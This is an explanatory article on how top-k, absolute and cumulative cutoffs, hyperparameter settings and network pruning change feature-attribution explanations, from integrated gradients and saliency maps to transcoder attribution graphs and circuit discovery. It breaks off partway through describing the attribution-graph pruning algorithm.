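# Sensitivity of feature-attribution explanations to pruning and threshold choices

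## Feature attributions, circuits and the cutoffs applied to them

A feature attribution scores each part of a model's input, or of its internal computation, by how much it contributed to an output. Researchers use attributions to explain neural networks, whose millions or billions of learned weights mean little to a person inspecting them one by one. In an image classifier, the scored parts are usually pixels, and the scores can be drawn over the image as a heat map. In a language model, they are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Newer methods score units inside the network and the connections between them.

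People seldom look at the full list of attribution scores because it is too long. Instead, an analyst chooses a cutoff and presents the scores above it as the explanation. Different reasonable cutoffs can give different explanations of the same output.

### Scoring pixels and tokens

A contribution only makes sense in comparison with something, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. The baseline could be an all-black picture for images, or zeros in place of each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) for text. Given a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$.

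Setting $a_i$ to the gradient, the obvious choice, can give no credit to a feature that changed the output. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the change in $x$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so $x$ gets no credit.

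Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

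Integrated gradients is one of dozens of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort the main families by five choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference point to use and which path to follow from the reference to the input. They conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input one half. An analyst who reports only scores above 0.6 would name the first input under integrated gradients and no input under Shapley–Shubik.

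### Transcoder features and attribution graphs

Scores on pixels or tokens leave out what happens between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, scores the network's internal components. Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer typically has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers read their input from it.

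Individual MLP neurons are awkward units of explanation because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders instead. A transcoder is a second, much wider network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with a penalty that keeps most of the transcoder's units inactive on any given token. These units, called features, are often easier to name than neurons. One feature that the paper examines in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, responds most directly to fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski", and so apparently to Polish surnames.

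Transcoders also make it easy to score the link between two features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, since the dot product is computed from the weights alone.

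In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic extended this into attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a weighted directed graph showing how tokens and internal features contribute to each other and to the output for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source times the strength of the connection to its target. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps fixed at their values for the prompt. This makes the contributions additive, so the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

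For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball", the graph contains two main routes. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general. The other starts at the name and raises the score of basketball.

Such a graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the original model's MLPs. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Error nodes make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but Ameisen and colleagues caution that the two models may still use different mechanisms. The graph also does not explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another.

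The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. This pruning changes the explanation but not the model. The literature also uses "pruning" for network pruning, which removes weights, neurons or layers from the model itself, usually to make it smaller or faster.

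### Circuits and how to score their edges

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation proposed to explain a behaviour. A pruned attribution graph is a circuit for one prompt. Much of the earlier research looks for task circuits, which should explain a behaviour across a dataset of prompts, and usually treats attention heads and MLPs as the nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at that level of detail.

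A task in this literature consists of a metric and a set of prompt pairs. In the subject–verb agreement task, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

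Activation patching measures what an edge contributes to such a task. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the activation on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and records the change in the metric or in a loss $L$. If the output barely changes, the edge did not carry the difference between "keys" and "key". The method intervenes on the model directly, but it needs a new run for every edge and every pair of prompts.

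Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtain scores for every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, in the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. In words, the score is gradient times activation difference. If patching would raise an activation by 3, and the loss grows by 0.2 per unit of that activation, EAP predicts that patching the edge raises the loss by 0.6.

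That prediction assumes that the slope stays the same from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, and often it does not. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects of actual patching and found a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$), with EAP overstating the effects roughly twofold. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the opposite error, where the loss is locally flat at the clean input, as in the one-variable example, so EAP underestimates an edge inside the network that matters causally.

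The cure is also the same. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, keeps the activation difference and averages the gradient over $m$ points on the line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings $e'$ to the clean prompt's embeddings $e$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

With $m = 5$, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects on each of six GPT-2 small tasks, and the correlation for plain EAP was always lower.

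*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm that moves through the graph from the output back towards the input. It applies real patching to each edge in turn and permanently removes the edge if the patch shifts the model's output distribution by less than a threshold $\tau$.

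### Scoring first, selection second

Almost all of these pipelines first compute a score for every item, then turn the scores into a set. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this as $C = \mathcal{A}(\{\hat S(e)\}, \Lambda)$, where the selection procedure $\mathcal{A}$, with settings $\Lambda$, produces the circuit $C$ from the estimated scores $\hat S(e)$ of all the components. The same two stages exist for inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish an attribution vector, which has a value for every feature, from a rationale, which is a set of features without values that analysts commonly obtain by taking the top few from such a vector.

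ACDC scores edges as it removes them, testing each one on the graph left by earlier removals. An edge's score therefore depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. Conmy and colleagues note one case where the testing order affected their results.

Three selection rules cover most of the practice:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ items with the highest scores.
- An absolute threshold keeps every item whose score reaches a fixed value.
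- A cumulative threshold goes down the ranking and keeps items until they hold a set share of the total score.

Researchers normally rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, because a component that works against the behaviour is also part of the mechanism.

Suppose five items, A to E, have scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. The running totals are 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00.

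| Rule | Setting | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 2 | A, B |
| Absolute threshold | 0.10 | A, B, C, D |
| Cumulative, total may not exceed the threshold | 0.9 | A, B, C |
| Cumulative, total must reach the threshold | 0.9 | A, B, C, D |

The usual measure of agreement between two such sets is the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Top-2 and the absolute cutoff of 0.10 share two of the four items in their union, so their Jaccard index is 0.5, even though both rules were applied to the same five numbers and neither setting is unusual.

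The last two rows of the table differ only in whether they keep the item that crosses the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' published pseudocode uses both versions in one algorithm. It keeps nodes while the running total is at most the threshold, and edges until the total is at least the threshold. The difference hardly matters when there are many thousands of small scores, but it can matter a great deal when there are a few large ones. If the scores were 0.92, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, a cumulative threshold of 0.9 would keep the first item under the "must reach" version and nothing under the "may not exceed" version.

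The rules also react differently when the scores change. Doubling all five original scores leaves the top-$k$ and cumulative selections the same, but the absolute cutoff of 0.10 then keeps everything. On the lopsided list, top-2 includes an item that holds 2% of the total, while the absolute cutoff keeps only one item. A higher $k$ or cumulative threshold keeps more, but a higher absolute threshold keeps less, so it is safer to describe settings as "tighter" when they keep less and "looser" when they keep more.

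With one list of scores and no ties, each of these rules keeps the top of the same ranking. The smaller of any two sets therefore lies inside the larger, and their Jaccard index is the smaller size divided by the larger. Real pipelines, however, usually apply several cutoffs in sequence. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, lists a $\tau$ of 0.001, a $k$ of 50 and a maximum of 1,000 among the parameters for building its graphs, and then prunes them with an 80% threshold for nodes and a 98% threshold for edges. If one cutoff is tightened and another loosened, the old and new circuits can each contain edges that the other lacks.

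### What varies and what stays fixed

Two explanations of "the same behaviour" can differ for at least four reasons, and studies of stability do not always keep them apart.

Two analyses may use different cutoffs, as in the table, or different scoring methods. Integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik divide the credit for a minimum differently, and EAP and EAP-IG rank edges differently. The analyses may also use different data, since a task circuit is computed from a sample of prompts and another sample gives different average scores. Méloux and colleagues study this effect by resampling the original dataset with replacement 100 times and rerunning the whole pipeline on each new dataset. They treat it separately from sensitivity to the analyst's methods.

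The fourth possibility is that the trained model itself differs. A network retrained from another random start may rely on different features, particularly where two features carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for two perfectly interchangeable features, no fixed ranking can match the trained models' attributions more than half the time.

Here the trained model stays fixed while the analyst changes settings that don't require retraining, mainly the cutoff. For example, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes a single attribution graph under several configurations and looks for the edges that survive in all of them. When two trained models get different explanations, both may be right, because the models may compute the output in different ways. With one model and one prompt there is only one computation, so any difference between explanations must come from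 the analysis. Both explanations may still be right, since a tight setting may just give a coarser summary of what a loose setting gives in detail.

### Stable is not the same as faithful

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the settings change, and faithful if it reflects what the model does. Comparing explanations with each other is enough to measure stability, without running the model again. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model, usually by removing or replacing parts of the model or of its input.

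For task circuits, Hanna and colleagues replace the activations on every edge outside the circuit with corrupted ones and check whether the model still performs the task. The circuit's faithfulness is $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the model's score with these replacements, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means the circuit alone accounts for the full performance. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72, which is decent evidence that the edges reflect real effects, though the match is far from perfect.

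There are two common tests for selected tokens. The sufficiency test deletes everything except the selected tokens and checks whether the prediction still holds, while the comprehensiveness test deletes the selected tokens and checks whether the prediction fails. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The cutoff also affects the results, because a cutoff loose enough to keep every token leaves the input unchanged, so the selection passes the sufficiency test without explaining anything.

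It is easy to construct an explanation that is stable but wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* mentions the extreme case, in which each of the $P$ features gets the score $1/P$ regardless of the model, so the scores are perfectly stable.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give a less artificial case in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A heat map that depends on what the model has learned should change as this happens, and maps of the plain gradient did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, showed no change on any architecture or dataset. They looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

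*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks built to remove the confounding. The verdict on that method is therefore less settled than it first looked, but the constant attribution is enough to establish the general point.

The overlap between two circuits also does not show how well one can perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a country from its capital with the circuit for naming the category a word belongs to. Their nodes had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it could not have predicted this difference.

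However, making an explanation more stable need not make it less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) separately measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to perturbations and how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The right amount of smoothing improved both measures. Too much smoothing would presumably make the attribution nearly constant, so a gain in stability is worth having only if someone has also checked faithfulness.

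## Heat maps and token scores: settings, cutoffs and pruned networks

A heat map depends on the analyst's choices even before they apply a cutoff. Most attribution methods have hyperparameters, settings that the user picks or leaves at a default, such as the number of random samples to average over. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was the first systematic study of how much these settings matter for image classifiers, and it found that many heat maps changed a great deal when the settings changed.

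### Changing one setting at a time

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same architectures but had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes designed to fool it. For each photograph, Bansal and colleagues made a reference heat map, changed one setting and compared the new map with the reference. Most of the settings belonged to four methods:

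- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They varied the number of copies, from 50 to 800, and the amount of noise.
- Sliding Patch covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the class probability falls. They varied the width of the square from 5 to 53 pixels and, in a separate test, by a single pixel.
- LIME divides the image into small regions of similar colour, called superpixels, greys out random subsets of them and estimates each region's contribution from the model's responses. They varied the random seed, the number of samples and the number of superpixels.
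- Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area whose blurring destroys the prediction. They varied the random seed, the blur radius and the number of search steps.

They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, the correlation between histograms of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the average SSIM for the two versions of ResNet-50.

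| Setting varied | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Sliding Patch, width 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Sliding Patch, width ±1 pixel | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 |

LIME did worst on the standard network, even though only the random seed changed. Adversarial training mostly made the maps steadier, but it lowered accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 56% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard one.

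The choice of similarity measure matters too. LIME's maps looked very similar across seeds when compared by edge direction. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to the superpixels, which give every map much the same outlines regardless of the superpixels' scores.

Some of this variation is sampling error. LIME estimates its scores from a random sample of masked images, so a larger sample should bring the scores from different seeds closer together. Changing the patch width, however, changes what is measured. Bansal and colleagues illustrated this with a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heat maps because covering a small part of the ball barely changed the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. No single width suits both pictures, and with a real photograph the user may not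 know how large the relevant object is.

More smoothing is not a safe fix, because it can hide real differences between networks. As the number of SmoothGrad copies rose, the maps for the standard ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained one, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. The two networks' plain gradient maps look different, and smoothing hid part of that difference. Averaging heat maps from several methods could do the same.

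### Why dataset averages hid the sensitivity

Researchers commonly judge an attribution method by its average accuracy over a dataset. Bansal and colleagues used three such scores. The localisation error measures how badly the heat map locates the main object. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the class probability falls. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image and tracks how fast the probability rises.

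For a single image, these scores could change a lot. With LIME on the standard ResNet-50, the standard deviation of an image's localisation error across seeds averaged 0.16, while the mean error was 0.30. The dataset average doesn't show this variation because changes on different images cancel out. Suppose one seed gives errors of 0.1 and 0.5 on two images, and another gives 0.5 and 0.1. Both explanations have changed greatly, but the average error is 0.3 each time.

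A setting that shifts the scores of most images in the same direction also changes the average score. When Bansal and colleagues varied the number of superpixels, the standard deviation of LIME's average Insertion score was about 130 times larger than when they varied the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of search steps had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius had 17 times the effect. Researchers comparing methods over a large dataset can therefore mostly ignore the seed, but it still matters to a doctor looking at the heat map for one scan.

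*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found similar problems in a different kind of attribution, which scores training examples by their influence on the model. Most of the methods it tested were sensitive to some setting. For one of them, raising a regularisation constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the evaluation score. The best settings also varied between datasets and models. Changing one setting could alter the sensitivity to another, so varying settings one at a time, as Bansal and colleagues did, can miss part of the effect.

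Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, checked how well LIME's linear approximation matched the networks they were explaining. The average fit ($R^2$) ranged from about 0.43 to 0.60 across six architectures, even with 1,200 masked versions of each image. A larger sample would make such scores more repeatable but would not make a linear approximation fit a nonlinear model.

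In one result from 2020, changing the patch width by a single pixel left the Sliding Patch maps for ResNet-50 almost identical, yet the localisation error varied with a standard deviation of 0.12 around a mean of 0.46. This suggests that cutoffs contribute to the variation. Locating an object usually means applying a cutoff to the heat map to select a region, and a tiny change in score can move a pixel near the cutoff in or out of that region.

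### From a heat map to an object mask

Weakly supervised object localisation means finding an object in an image with a classifier trained only on labels for whole images. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe the usual procedure in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. The method scores each pixel, and the researcher rescales the scores within each image, typically to run from 0 to 1. Pixels that score at least the cutoff $\tau$ form a mask, and the predicted box is the tightest one around the mask's largest connected region. The box counts as correct if its Jaccard index (called intersection over union in this literature) with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5.

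Some researchers fixed $\tau$, usually at 0.2, while others tuned it. This choice can determine which method looks better. In an invented example, two methods score the same row of six pixels, and the object occupies pixels 1 to 4.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Method B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

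At $\tau = 0.2$, method B finds the object exactly, while method A keeps only pixels 1 and 2 and gets a Jaccard index of 0.5. At $\tau = 0.1$, method A finds the object exactly, while method B includes one extra pixel and gets 0.8. Which method scores higher therefore depends on the threshold, even though both rank the pixels in the same order. Keeping the top four pixels instead would give the same mask for both.

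Choe and colleagues proposed two measures that remove this dependence. The measure for boxes scores each method at its best threshold, and the one for pixel masks summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Published accuracy had risen since the original method, class activation mapping (CAM), from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Under the new protocol, however, the five newer methods that Choe and colleagues tested were not a major improvement over CAM.

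The protocol also gave every method the same number of images with known object locations for tuning, so the threshold was only one of two causes of the apparent progress. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the study, examines the threshold separately. The best threshold differed widely between datasets and architectures, while the threshold-free scores did not differ significantly. One of the newer methods tended to produce flatter maps, like method B in the example, so a fixed threshold could make a method look better even if it didn't rank pixels any better.

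Picking the best threshold for each method requires the true boxes. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that doing so overestimates the accuracy a user would get in practice, whereas automatic rules for choosing $\tau$ underestimate it.

An analyst explaining a model has a harder task, because a human-drawn box shows where the object is, not what the model used. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on water. If water is better evidence of a duck than the duck's feet are, any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. A heat map that highlights the water may therefore be a faithful explanation of the model even if it is a poor mask of the duck.

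The cutoff also affects how stable a method appears, so a stability figure for a thresholded map means little without the size of the selection. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each of their models, which predict how authentic people find an AI-generated image. They compared the versions' heat maps, keeping the top 5%, 15% or 25% of pixels. For the DenseNet161 architecture, the average Jaccard index was 0.41, 0.52 and 0.58 respectively, while the correlation between the full maps was 0.78. Part of the rise occurs because larger selections overlap more by chance. The expected index is about 0.03 for two random selections of 5% of the pixels and about 0.14 for two of 25%.

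### When the network itself changes

Pruning a network changes the model as well as the explanation. For example, suppose a model computes $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ on a dataset where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Deleting the smaller weight and retraining raises the remaining weight to 1. The new model computes $x_1$ and makes the same prediction on every example in the dataset. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4 before pruning and 1 and 0 afterwards. Each explanation is correct for its model. The two models would give different outputs for the input (1, 0), which is not in the dataset.

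A changed explanation after network pruning is not by itself evidence that the attribution method is unreliable, even if accuracy stays the same. In *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, Tan (2024) removed only the least important neurons. Prediction performance did not change noticeably, but the explanations changed dramatically. Tan concludes that most popular explanation methods are not robust enough for even the simplest pruning. The result could also mean that the removed neurons mattered little to accuracy but affected which inputs the network relied on. Telling these two interpretations apart would require comparing the original and pruned networks on altered inputs as well as on the original test set.

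Other researchers partly avoid the problem by asking whether the pruned network's explanation is faithful to that network. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. They then deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained the network, repeating this cycle until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, with no clear trend.

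To test faithfulness, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how fast accuracy fell. Plain gradient maps did best at about 20% pruning. The faithfulness of integrated gradients barely changed up to that point and was best at 50–70%, but its maps looked sharpest at 10–30% and noisier beyond that. *Smaller is Better* (2025), by largely the same team, reports that pruning improved faithfulness on images for vehicle systems. One pruning scheme was an exception in one test, but it was among the best with SmoothGrad maps.

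In these comparisons, a steep fall in accuracy can mean either that the heat map identified the important pixels or that the pruned network is more sensitive to missing pixels. Testing each network on images with pixels removed in random order would help to separate the two, since a fragile network would also lose accuracy quickly in that test.

Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied networks that label each pixel of an image with an object class and also estimate its distance from the camera and the angle of the surface it shows. They explained the outputs with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them into a coarse heat map. Because Grad-CAM needs categories, they sorted the distances into five ranges and the surface angles into eight. They then masked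 image regions in order of importance and measured how much the output changed.

When pruning removed whole channels or filters, faithfulness for the distance task was stable until about 75% of the network was gone. For surface angles it hardly changed until 90%, and for object classes it fell only around 90%. Deleting individual connections had little effect on faithfulness at any level tested. However, Demetriou and colleagues paired each pruning method with a different model setup, and they used the DeepLab architecture only with the method that deleted individual connections, so the architecture could explain that method's advantage. They also point out that the networks whose faithfulness fell sharply performed poorly too, so few people would want to use them.

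### Removing attention layers from language models

The results for language models are more mixed. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 32 or 36 layers each. They started with the layers whose output was most similar to their input, and did not retrain the models. On eight datasets of questions and text classification, removing up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases.

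Tropeano and colleagues scored the input tokens with LIME and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The highest-scoring tokens of the original and pruned models usually overlapped less as more layers were removed. Lower overlap shows only that the explanations changed, so they also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens and averaging over these cutoffs. Both scores measure how much the model's confidence falls, which should be a lot when the top tokens are deleted (comprehensiveness) and little when only those tokens are kept (sufficiency).

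The table shows accuracy and LIME's comprehensiveness for three cases. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, and SST-2 is a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative.

| Layers removed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B on BoolQ, accuracy | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.772 | 0.501 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.316 | 0.195 | −0.003 |
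| Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, accuracy | 0.821 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.384 | 0.088 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.333 | 0.373 |
| Llama-2 7B on SST-2, accuracy | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.123 | −0.012 | 0.246 |

Mistral follows the expected pattern, with comprehensiveness and accuracy falling together once the damage is severe. For Llama-3, removing one layer cut comprehensiveness by three quarters and removing three more restored most of it, while accuracy hardly changed. This is hard to explain as a steady loss of faithfulness. Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2 is near chance and identical at every level of pruning shown, which suggests that the model gives nearly every sentence the same label, leaving little for an attribution to explain.

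Tropeano and colleagues counted 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method in which pruning made explanations less faithful. These included all 30 combinations with multiple-choice questions, but only 8 of the 16 with Llama-3. Pruning also often lowered sufficiency, which counts as an improvement.

One reason both scores can fall together is that both are differences in confidence. If deleting the top tokens halves a model's confidence, a starting confidence of 0.9 falls by 0.45, but one that pruning has already lowered to 0.6 falls by only 0.30. The pruned model gets a lower comprehensiveness score even though it relies on those tokens to the same degree. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that falling confidence may account for part of their result.

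They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Pruning worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, but the Qwen-3 models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks, possibly because their confidence and accuracy fell together. The overlap between the top-scoring tokens and the words that human annotators marked as relevant stayed fairly stable throughout, so a person checking whether the explanations looked sensible would probably have missed the changes in the other measures.

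### Pruning to sharpen a heat map

Pruning can also be a step in producing the explanation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) proposes pruning a network separately for each image, on the grounds that neurons with little effect on the prediction only add noise to the gradient. In its first pass, the method, PruneGrad, scores each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, which estimates how much the output would change without that neuron. The estimate uses the same approximation as EAP, with zero in place of the corrupted activation. In the second pass, PruneGrad switches off the lowest-scoring neurons and takes the gradient of the reduced network with respect to the pixels.

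This procedure has a cutoff too. Khakzar and colleagues found that they could switch off roughly half of the neurons without changing the output. This is partly trivial, because about half of the neurons in their smallest network already had zero activation on a typical image. For ResNet-50, they set the cutoff where the output changed by 15% on average, which meant switching off 70% of the neurons. Switching off more than 80% changed the output substantially.

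The weights do not change, so the full network remains available for testing. In one test, Khakzar and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring pixels and checked whether the full network's output stayed the same. PruneGrad did best among the methods they compared. In a second test, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels, retrained a network on the altered images and measured the loss of accuracy. The standard version of PruneGrad did not beat Grad-CAM in this test, but a version that scores an intermediate layer did. The second test is weaker evidence about the original network because the retrained one may use other features.

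PruneGrad's heat map describes the reduced network, whose output may differ from the original network's by about 15%. Pruning an attribution graph, by contrast, does not change the model.

Re Depaolini and Hasson prune for a similar purpose but by a different criterion. Each of their models adds a small network, the head, to a pretrained image network with fixed weights. The head turns the image features into an authenticity rating. Before applying Grad-CAM, they switch off each channel of the last convolutional layer in turn and measure the prediction error on the images they want to explain. They remove the channel whose absence reduces the error most, and repeat until no removal reduces it further. The head and the remaining channels keep their weights.

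This procedure measures error as the distance from the human ratings, whereas Khakzar and colleagues tried to stay close to the network's own output. If a channel strongly influences the model but makes its predictions worse, the procedure removes it, and the heat map no longer shows that influence. The resulting map may show more clearly which features help to predict human judgements, which is Re Depaolini and Hasson's aim. As an explanation of the original model, however, it leaves out some of the reasons for the model's mistakes.

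## How an attribution graph is pruned, step by step

The pruning algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published first removes the nodes with little influence on the output. It then recalculates its scores and removes minor edges between the remaining nodes. Because of this recalculation, changing the node threshold can change which edges survive, even between nodes that remain under both the old and new thresholds.

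### From edge weights to influence

The raw weight $w_{s \to t}$ of an edge is the contribution of node $s$ to node $t$, and it can be positive or negative. The algorithm takes its absolute value and divides by the total for all the edges into $t$:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|w_{s \to t}|}{\sum_r |w_{r \to t}|}$$

The inputs to each node now add up to 1. This keeps their proportions but discards their size, so raw inputs of 30 and 10 become 0.75 and 0.25, as do raw inputs of 0.3 and 0.1.

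The matrix $A$ covers direct connections only. A feature in an early layer may affect the output mainly through other features, so the algorithm also counts indirect paths. The strength of a path is the product of the normalised weights along it. The entries of $A^2$ add up the strengths of all two-edge paths, the entries of $A^3$ do the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

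$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path can loop.

A graph usually has several output nodes, one for each likely next token. The influence of node $s$ is the strength of its paths to each output node $k$, weighted by the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to that token:

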